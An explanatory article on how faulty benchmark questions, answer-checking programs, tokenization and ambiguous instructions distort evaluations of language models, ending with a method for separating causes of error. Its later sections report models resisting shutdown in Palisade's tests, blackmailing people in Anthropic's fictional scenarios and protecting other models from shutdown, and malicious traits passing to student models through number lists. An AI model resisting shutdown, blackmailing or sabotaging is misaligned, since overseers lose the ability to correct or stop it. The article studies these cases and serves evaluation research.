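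The gains from correcting questions are less certain than those from reading numbers properly. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and checked whether models could solve the new version. If they couldn't, the researchers repeated the process or, if they considered the original ambiguous, reworded it. This procedure favours versions that models can solve, so it could remove some real failures along with the faults in the questions. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that rewording may have changed the difficulty. Scores close to 100% on the corrected questions result partly from how the researchers chose those questions.

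### Fifteen older benchmarks

MGSM's questions come from GSM8K, a larger set in English. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from GSM8K and fourteen other benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Models already scored highly on many of these benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong keys. They relabelled all the questions in one benchmark, which was about images, by hand. On the other benchmarks, they would have missed any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the key, so their counts of faulty questions are minimums.

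The researchers removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions and corrected the answer key for one. That is 9%, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. One removed question begins with ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". Across the fourteen text benchmarks, the researchers removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected only 26 answer keys, so poor wording was much more common than a wrong key.

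They then compared the number of failures before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Faulty questions or keys | Share of failures due to these faults |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 30 of 300 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 48% |
| MMLU, high school mathematics | 2 of 270 | 5% |
| Three reading benchmarks | 209 of 750 | 77–91% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 10% |

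Faults caused more than half of the failures on eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, and just under half on GSM8K. Two logic benchmarks had no faults, probably because a program generated their questions.

These percentages provide little evidence about notation, because Vendrow and colleagues took care to exclude its effects. For the reading benchmarks, they had GPT-4o accept equivalent answers, such as "five" where the key has "5", before counting failures. For open-ended mathematics questions, they told the models to answer with a whole number and no extra formatting.

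The study also found that faulty questions did not explain all of the models' errors. All 24 model versions made at least one mistake on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, averaging 5.2. OpenAI's o1 made two with its high reasoning setting. The models dated from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

Some of these failures followed a pattern. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students need buses with 6 seats each. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 / 6 is 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the earlier one in over 85% of cases. Neither mistake depends on how anyone writes or reads a number, so both appear to be computation errors.

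### Altered versions of GSM8K

Faults in questions can also distort broader conclusions about reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as evidence that models imitate familiar solutions instead of reasoning.

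Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change for only eight. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. Larger numbers have more digits and often more tokens, which can make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning. After they accounted for number size, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant.

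A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. But the analysis undermines the claim that all the models share a general weakness, and it suggests that some of the drop came from calculating with longer numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that were supposed to be irrelevant, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, did not release these questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, therefore used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar clauses, which produced a similar drop. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the total. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by at most two percentage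 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

This suggests that many of the original failures were reasonable responses to unclear questions, but doesn't prove it, because Apple's clauses may have been less ambiguous. A language model did the filtering, so the filter could also favour clauses that language models easily dismiss. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

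### Programs that check mathematical answers

Scoring programs for more advanced mathematics have to be more elaborate, because the same answer can be written in several ways, such as 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4. Developers also use such programs in training to decide which answers to reward.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four answer-checking programs on 4,990 correct answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they gave different verdicts on half of the answers. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection.

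One program also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a difference of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one once the correct number reached 10,000.

Models don't produce Xin's variants at equal rates, so these figures don't measure how many points a model loses. Other researchers have checked answers that models actually wrote.

| Study | Answers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | correct answers to mathematics problems | programs rejected 14% |
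| Xu and colleagues | answers that a program had marked wrong | 38.5% were right |
| *General-Reasoner* | answers in many subjects that a model judged correct | a program accepted 22.2% |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs that check answers. On average, the programs rejected 14% of correct answers, and 22% on a more difficult set of problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. These figures look contradictory mainly because the first two are percentages of correct answers and the last is a percentage of accepted answers.

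Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a program had rejected and found that about 87,000 were correct. Their abstract mistakenly describes this as 38% of all responses. The program wrongly rejected less than 9% of the total, since they had collected four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality.

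The very low acceptance rate in *General-Reasoner* (2025) reflects the type of answer. Its questions came from many subjects, and the scoring program did worst with lists and free text. The reference judgements also came from another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which may have accepted some wrong answers.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. Scores based on these checkers are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

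The benchmark FrontierMath accepts only numbers and other mathematical objects that a program can compare, according to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). The paper's own benchmark instead uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade short answers, and the paper reports that the model's grades were nearly identical to those of human graders. Neither method corrects for errors in the answer key.

### Fault rates on other benchmarks

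FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, has had many faulty problems. Its first three tiers contain 300 problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), and Tier 4 contains another 50. In May 2026, its developer, Epoch AI, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Together, these are 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, though some of the corrections may have been minor.

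*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and found that 16 had a wrong or physically impossible reference answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Answer keys for such difficult questions are harder to write correctly, and fewer people can check them.

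Rates of faulty questions are generally lower on easier tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, contain errors. Its own audit of Arabic benchmarks found that about half of the faulty questions had a wrong answer key and that translated benchmarks were particularly prone to errors, as MGSM was. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a check of statistics exams written for people, which found two wrong keys in a 28-question exam and none in a 40-question exam.

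Some fault rates are high because auditors chose questions they expected to be faulty. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions from a medical test, most of which leading models had missed or disagreed about, and flagged 125 (20%). Removing these raised every model's score by only two to three points and barely changed the ranking. On 94 of the questions, all twelve models were marked wrong but at least eight gave the same answer. The auditor found fault with 59 of these (63%). Such agreement is therefore a useful sign that the answer key may be wrong, although models can also share a mistake, and the auditing model can share it too.

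The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of questions. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious pairs in the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbot responses is better, which alignment researchers use to train and test models. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 of the labels as wrong, but only 38 were marked wrong by all three models used in the audit. No calculation can settle which response is better, so the error rate among the flagged pairs is 42% or 8%, depending on how much agreement one requires.

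*MisleadQA* (2026) reported that 149 of 150 questions passed its audit, but the auditors assumed that the source facts were correct and checked only whether the text had the intended form. Its very low error rate may therefore not be comparable with those from other audits.

Statistical methods can find faulty questions more efficiently. A question may be faulty if generally strong models miss it and weaker models get it right. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* uses such patterns to select questions for human review. Using a related method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that 81% of flagged questions had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. Land also notes that developers often build new benchmarks from old ones, which copies the errors. Poor results on two benchmarks with the same fault are therefore not independent evidence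 of a model's weakness.

Audits can have bugs too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test of whether changing the format of multiple-choice questions affects models' answers. Because of a programming error, none of the changes reached the prompts used for scoring. If the researchers had not noticed the error, the models would have seemed perfectly robust to the format changes.

### Why one benchmark's rate does not carry over

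The number of faulty questions in a benchmark can overstate how many failures they cause. On GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues found 27 faulty questions among 300, but correcting them reduced the average number of failures by only about five, from 10.1 to 5.2. Models usually gave the expected answer to a faulty question, perhaps because the intended meaning was easy to guess or because the models had seen the question and its answer in training.

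The faults therefore lower the average model's score by about 1.6 percentage points. This loss is a larger share of a model's failures when the model makes fewer other mistakes. The table compares a fixed loss of 1.6 points with the effect of a scoring program that rejects 14% of correct answers, the average that Huang and colleagues found.

| Real error rate | Share of apparent failures that are artefacts, with a loss of 1.6 points | The same share if the program rejects 14% of correct answers |
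|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 93% |
| 10% | 14% | 56% |
| 50% | 3% | 12% |

For example, a model with a real error rate of 10% answers 90% of the questions correctly. If the program rejects 14% of those correct answers, it adds 12.6 percentage points of false errors to the 10 points of real ones, so 56% of the reported errors are false (12.6 / 22.6).

The same faults thus explain most of the apparent failures of a very accurate model but few of those of a weak one, so the high percentages come mainly from benchmarks that models have nearly solved. As models improve, artefacts make up a growing share of the remaining failures unless someone corrects the benchmark. On a harder test, even a high rate of wrong answer keys may barely lower a weak model's score, because it would have failed most of those questions anyway.

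The effect of notation on scores also varies with which formats a model uses and which the scoring program can read. Within MGSM alone, correcting how the program read numbers removed 75% of Gemma 3 27B's errors in Bengali, half of GPT-5's in French, and none of any model's in German.

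## Behaviour that was read as misalignment

Just as faulty tests can make a capable model look weak, tokenization and ambiguity might make a model look misaligned, as if it were pursuing aims that its developers and users don't want. In four well-known cases, a model's behaviour looked dishonest, hostile or disobedient but may have had a simpler cause. None of the work on these cases estimates how many reported alignment failures have such causes, and the rate can't be estimated from four cases that drew attention because they were strange.

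### A miscount in ChatGPT's voice mode

In a video posted on 13 September 2026, the content creator Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three, although there are four. It then spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and repeated that there were three. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that it kept to this answer through several corrections. When it seemed to give up, Husk asked whether it agreed, and it said the answer was still three.

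Tokens that hide a word's spelling might explain the first answer, but they can't explain the later ones. By then the model had produced all nine letters separately, including the four e's, so the later answers are computation errors. It also isn't clear that the model received "seventeen" as text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes the original voice mode, which turned speech into text before a language model processed it, as a previous approach. If the newer system handles speech more directly, findings about how tokenizers split written words may not apply to it.

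Voice mode also falsely told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that it was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. The video is therefore poor evidence about GPT-6. The false statement need not have been a lie, since a model can identify itself reliably only if its training or instructions include the right name. In April, Willison (2026) had described the same gap between a voice mode that fails simple questions and a coding model that can restructure a whole program in an hour.

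The model's persistence is harder to explain. The conversation already contained several statements that the answer was three, which may have made another one likely. Training a model not to give in to mistaken users could also make it resist correction when the user is right. Starting a new conversation with the word already spelled out would test the first idea, because there would be no earlier answer to repeat.

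A fixed false belief about the word seems less likely, because the answer has varied. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reports that Husk asked GPT-Live-1 the same question the day after its release, and the model answered two. Another user found that it also failed on "strawberry". These are single attempts, but they look more like unreliable counting than an effort to deceive.

### Tokens that models rarely met in training

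*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Cooper and Watkins, 2023) described a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. They are now known as glitch tokens, and the most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. Some of the models' replies insulted Watkins, and others seemed evasive. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, a collection of posts from February 2023, ChatGPT very reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat the string.

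The likely cause is that the tokenizer and the model are trained separately. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's training text to get its own token, yet rare in the model's training text. The model then sees that token too rarely to learn much about it, even if the string is a readable word to the user, and the token's embedding stays close to its random starting values.

The pattern of wrong answers supports a tokenization error over deliberate evasion, which would be unlikely to produce the same odd word every time. An older model, text-davinci-002, reliably said "disperse" where ChatGPT said "distribute", and the person who reported this could use such replies to work out which models had a common origin. A more direct test for a segmentation error would be to give the model the same characters in more familiar tokens.

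Rare training might explain why a nearly meaningless token produced an unrelated word, but it doesn't explain why one produced an insult. Cooper and Watkins also found that many of these tokens gave varying output at temperature 0, the setting that turns randomness off. This could happen if several continuations were almost equally likely, so that tiny rounding differences decided between them.

There is little evidence on current models. Braun (2025) writes on a personal blog that researchers have patched the original anomaly and that chatbots now calmly explain what SolidGoldMagikarp was. But this string, like "strawberry", has been discussed so widely that models may have learned about it from their training text. Later tokenizers have different token lists, which may include other strings that are rare in training text, and testing only the famous examples from 2023 would miss them.

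### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through text that has no apparent connection with it. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. A model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love owls and then continues lists of numbers.
2. A program discards any output that isn't a properly formatted list.
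3. The researchers train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names owls more often than a student trained on ordinary lists.

The effect also occurred with teacher models that gave malicious answers. According to Scientific American, student models trained on their numbers were more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. This behaviour was misaligned even if tokens explain how the students acquired it.

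*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposed such an explanation. A model scores each possible next token t as h · u_t, the dot product of its hidden state h and the token's output vector u_t. If an instruction shifts the hidden state by a small amount ε in the direction of the vector for "owl", the score of every other token changes by ε(u_owl · u_t). A number whose vector points partly in the same direction therefore becomes more likely too. The teacher writes this number slightly more often, the student learns to do the same, and because the two vectors overlap, the student's score for "owl" also rises.

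Zur and colleagues argue that such links are unavoidable because a model has far more tokens than its hidden state has dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. A reader of their post objected that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles anyway. If so, any strong links would have to come from training and not just from the limited number of dimensions.

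The researchers' experiments gave the idea some support. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it named cats as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. The numbers linked to an animal also appeared more often in that animal's training lists. Preventing the teacher from choosing unlikely tokens reduced the success rate of subliminal learning from 60% to about 28%, so the researchers concluded that unlikely tokens were only part of the explanation.

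Their main example links "owl" to the number 087, but Qwen2.5-7B tokenizes numbers digit by digit and has no token for 087. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) examined how much this matters by measuring whether numbers that become more likely when a model is prompted to love an animal also make that animal more likely. The average correlation was 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has single tokens for three-digit numbers, and about −0.05 in two small Qwen3 models when the score included all three digits.

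A different way of scoring the Qwen models gave a positive correlation, but only because it mixed numbers of different lengths. The link seems weak in Llama and absent in the two Qwen3 models, although subliminal learning works well in Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen3 models are newer and much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B.

Other experiments also count against linked tokens as the main cause:

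- A reader of Zur and colleagues' post pointed to a test in the original study that rearranged the numbers within each response. The same numbers were still there, but much less of the preference carried over.
- Schrodi and colleagues restricted training to tokens without such links, and the effect persisted, according to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.
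- Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, replaced the numbers with chess moves and still found an effect, though a weaker one.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they concluded that no specific number carries the preference. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a difference too small to identify a single list can add up over the 10,000 lists used in training. Zur and colleagues could identify the animal from the frequencies in a whole dataset. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found that as small models became better at passing on a preference for dogs, the first numbers their teachers chose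 became less varied.

Blank and colleagues propose a different main cause. They averaged the difference between a model's hidden states with and without the instruction to love an animal. This gave them a steering vector, a direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The student had learned a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of its new preference. On this account, the lists carry traces of a shift in the teacher's whole internal state, and the student reproduces the shift when it learns to imitate the lists.

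This also helps predict which preferences a student will acquire. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals, and those whose vectors had a strong effect on the original model tended to pass to the student. None of the four preferences whose vectors had no effect did.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a training method that adds small matrices to a model instead of adjusting all its weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before this training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned them in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's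 own prompt.

Linked tokens can still matter in other settings. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for every token except one name. The students' probability for that name still rose to 40% on average. When Madl removed the overlap between the name's output vector and those of related tokens, the effect nearly vanished, while random changes of the same size made no difference. Madl concludes that no single mechanism explains all such transfers.

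For lists of numbers, the evidence now favours a shift in the model's internal state, rather than linked tokens, as the explanation. It is still unclear why models differ so much. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, which is similar in size to the Qwen model they tested.

### Conflicting instructions about shutdown

The dispute over shutdown tests is about ambiguous instructions rather than ambiguous notation, specifically what a model should do when two instructions conflict. No number or date in these tests has two meanings.

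In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models did not comply with a shutdown notice. The models were working through a series of mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models tested (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Some press coverage raised the possibility of a "survival drive".

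Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, suggested a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The user had asked the model to finish the problems, and shutting down would prevent this, but the instructions did not specify whether finishing or allowing the shutdown took priority. To test this explanation, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

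| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, and shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

The measure counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers first, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it resisted in the other 93% of runs. Full compliance in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

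The wording that achieved 100% compliance both gave shutdown priority and told the model how to comply, so that result alone doesn't show which change mattered. The test in the last row used the original instructions but removed the conflict, and Gemini complied every time.

With the clearer wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. In a small replication with o4-mini, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* found resistance in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none with wording modelled on DeepMind's.

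Palisade also tested clearer instructions and replied that ambiguity was not the whole explanation. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes its conclusion that removing ambiguity reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it". Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

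Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The position of the instruction may explain this difference, since BlueDot notes that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

Grok 4's 67% result is hard to attribute to ambiguity in the ordinary sense. An instruction to accept shutdown even if the task is unfinished makes clear that shutdown takes priority over finishing the task, and most human readers would understand it. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post made a similar point about the milder wording, comparing it to telling someone to let go of their pen if anybody tries to take it during a quiz.

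One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a sudden warning there might be part of the game. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support, though it is not a sure guide to the model's behaviour. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance instruction, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. A model that reasons this way may have misjudged the situation even though it understood the words.

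Palisade and the DeepMind researchers both think the models were largely trying to finish the task, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. It is harder to say how worrying that is. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running, so a capable system might resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. Critics of the DeepMind analysis argue that the models reasoned this way in the tests, and that a clear order only outweighs this reasoning for now.

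Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that unclear instructions could lead to harmful accidents, but argue that behaviour so sensitive to wording is little evidence that a model is pursuing its own agenda. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model, on one task where continuing to work harmed nobody.

Results from other scenarios are mixed. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* repeated Anthropic's experiments in which models could blackmail or otherwise harm people in a fictional company. Warnings not to harm anyone had little effect, but an explicit order of priorities reduced harmful behaviour, and more specific orderings reduced it further. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did no harm even with the original prompts, although Claude usually identified the scenario as a test.

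Anthropic's results are harder to attribute to conflicting instructions, because most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the system replacing them would have the same priorities.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a similar disagreement. Google DeepMind researchers found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal, and that businesses rarely use such language. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and one member told Fortune that their prompts had no such language. Emphasis on the goal therefore can't explain every such result, though a model may still infer from other features of a test that it should intervene.

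## How an evaluation can separate the causes

Researchers clarified the disputes over shutdown tests and subliminal learning by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the tests. The same method can sort ordinary wrong answers by cause. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes a general version. It divides the production of an answer into stages, including the raw text, the tokens, the internal computation and the written output. An evaluator changes one stage and measures how far the error rate falls. Dividing that fall by the original error rate gives the share of errors recovered. Boman cautions that the stages interact, so a lower error rate doesn't make the changed stage the only cause. The paper reports no results from these tests.

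### Six changes in order

Suppose a British user asks a model for the date 30 days after 03/07/2023. The user means 3 July, so the right answer is 2 August, but the model answers 6 April. An evaluator can look for the cause by trying six changes in order. The first is to the scoring, because every later comparison depends on it, and the last is the one that can correct the most kinds of error at once.

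| Change | What a gain points to | What else could produce the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Check the answer key and the reading of answers | Scoring error | A lenient program that accepts wrong answers |
| State the convention | Convention error | Extra help, or the effect of any added sentence |
| Rewrite the item in an unambiguous form | Convention error | New tokens, or an easier task |
| Change the segmentation | Segmentation error | Extra tokens, or a small disturbance to the prompt |
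| Supply the rule | A rule the model lacks or doesn't use | A warning about the special case |
| Allow written reasoning or a tool | Computation error | The model regroups digits or settles the convention while writing |

To check the scoring, the evaluator recomputes the answer key, ideally with two independent programs as *SemVerBench* did, and reads a sample of the rejected answers. A faulty scoring program can create a difference between two conditions as well as lower both scores. In some of the search experiments in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), the program read the answer from the last line beginning "Exact answer:" and counted a missing line as incorrect. Under such a rule, a prompt change that makes a model omit the line looks like a loss of ability. The evaluator should also read some accepted answers, since a looser program can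 accept wrong ones.

The evaluator can state the convention by adding a sentence such as "the day comes first". Before running this test, the evaluator should compute the answer under each convention. The model's answer of 6 April is correct if the date is read as 7 March, which suggests a convention error. An answer that is wrong under both readings, such as 5 August, suggests a computation error.

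An added sentence may help simply by making the model reconsider, as the wrong hints did in *SemVerBench*. A good control is to tell the model in a separate run that the month comes first. If it answers 2 August under one instruction and 6 April under the other, it is following the stated convention. If it answers 2 August under both, the sentence had some other effect.

Rewriting the date as "3 July 2023" removes the ambiguity even for a model that ignores instructions about conventions. But it also changes the tokens and can make the task easier, as writing 13.80 for 13.8 did. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a classifier to find underspecified questions, which don't contain enough information to determine the answer. It flagged between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions in each of four general-knowledge benchmarks. Rewriting the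 flagged questions raised GPT-4o's score on one benchmark from 37.0% to 57.3%.

The model that rewrote the questions could see the expected answers, so the researchers treat this gain as an upper limit. Rewriting a question to fit its answer key can also hide a fault in the key. One question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". These are two pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner, but the key accepts only Mendelssohn. If the rewritten question asks only about Mendelssohn's piece, the improvement will seem to come from clearer wording, although accepting both answers would have fixed the problem.

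When the evaluator changes the segmentation, random cuts of about the same length are the natural control.

A question can state the convention by naming Cargo, or it can go further and supply the rule that `>1` means 2.0.0 or later. For the date, the rule might be that July has 31 days. Prompts that give a full list of rules or an irrelevant rule make good controls.

Written reasoning comes last because it can correct almost any source of error except scoring. While writing, a model can spell out a token, choose a convention, recall a rule or carry out a calculation it couldn't do in one step. Larni and colleagues point out that switching reasoning on can also change the prompt template, the output length and, for some models, the training involved. A tool gives clearer evidence because the evaluator can see what the model passes to it. If the model asks a calendar program to add 30 days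 to 7 March when the question meant another date, the model has misread the date, even if the program calculates correctly.

### Repaired and broken items

An evaluation should test each change on every item, including those the model got right. Retesting only the failures makes almost any change look useful, because models don't always repeat their answers. In the 2026 study *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a second run with the same prompt. The totals are nearly equal, but the model gave the same verdict on only 11 items, so it went from right to wrong on four and from wrong to right on three. If the researchers had retested only the nine failures from the first run, a third of them would have recovered without any change. The 9.11 reports from July 2024 have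 this weakness of retesting only failures.

McNemar's test takes account of changes in both directions. Let b be the number of items that a change repairs and c the number that it breaks. Items with the same result in both conditions drop out, since they carry no information about the difference. If the change has no real effect, b and c should be about equal. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the same prompts in Chinese and English, gives the statistic as

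χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For 30 repaired items and 10 broken ones, this is 20² / 40 = 400 / 40 = 10. A value that large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.002. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 19² / 40 = 9.03 and a probability of about 0.003. An exact calculation is safer when few items change, and here it gives about 0.002.

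A second change might repair 110 items and break 90. The net gain is still 20 items, but the statistic is only 400 / 200 = 2, with a p-value of about 0.16. This change mostly alters which items are answered correctly, and an accuracy table would not distinguish it from the first change.

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. If 30 of 200 answers become correct and 10 become incorrect, accuracy might rise from 60% to 70%. The paired test then gives a p-value of about 0.002, while a test that treats the two runs as separate samples gives about 0.04. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, however. The same 40 changes would raise accuracy by only one point in a test of 2,000 items.

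Larni and colleagues used the corrected version to examine the palindrome task on which written reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse. Their published figures imply that, of 800 items, the model got 55 wrong only when it reasoned and 2 wrong only when it didn't, so the decline was not just random variation. With reasoning, the model answered "no" too often. Its accuracy on real palindromes fell from 90.75% to 77.25%, while its accuracy on other strings was almost perfect with or without reasoning.

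Running several tests raises the risk of a false positive. With five independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Holm's correction limits this risk by requiring the smallest probability to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The example's 0.002 would pass with five tests, where the limit is 0.01, but not with the 40 tests in the study with Claude Opus 5, where the limit is 0.00125.

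### Two causes at once

Testing changes separately can miss errors that have two causes. An evaluator can test the same items with the notation convention stated, with the segmentation changed, and with both changes.

| | Canonical segmentation | New segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Convention not stated | 60% | 66% |
| Convention stated | 75% | 85% |

Stating the convention alone adds 15 points and changing the segmentation alone adds 6, so if the effects simply added, the result would be 81%. The result with both changes is 85%, and the extra 4 points come from the interaction between the two changes.

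Dividing by the original error rate of 40% gives the share of errors recovered, which is 37.5% for the convention, 15% for the segmentation and 62.5% for both together. The separate shares add up to 52.5%, so the interaction accounts for another 10%. After both changes, 37.5% of the errors remain.

The separate shares don't add up because items differ in which changes they need. Some need both, for example when a model can't locate the boundaries in a date and would also choose the wrong order. Neither change repairs these items alone, so the separate shares omit them and their sum is too small. Other items can be repaired by either change, so they are counted twice and the sum is too large. If neither change causes new errors, the interaction equals the percentage of items that need both changes minus the percentage that either would repair. The 4-point interaction could mean that 4% of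 items need both, or that 10% need both and 6% would respond to either. The interaction could therefore be zero even if many items need both changes, as long as equally many would respond to either.

The shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the shares of deaths from oesophageal cancer attributed to smoking, alcohol and three other risk factors add up to 115.8%. Removing any one of several jointly necessary causes would have prevented the same death, so that death counts towards the share of each.

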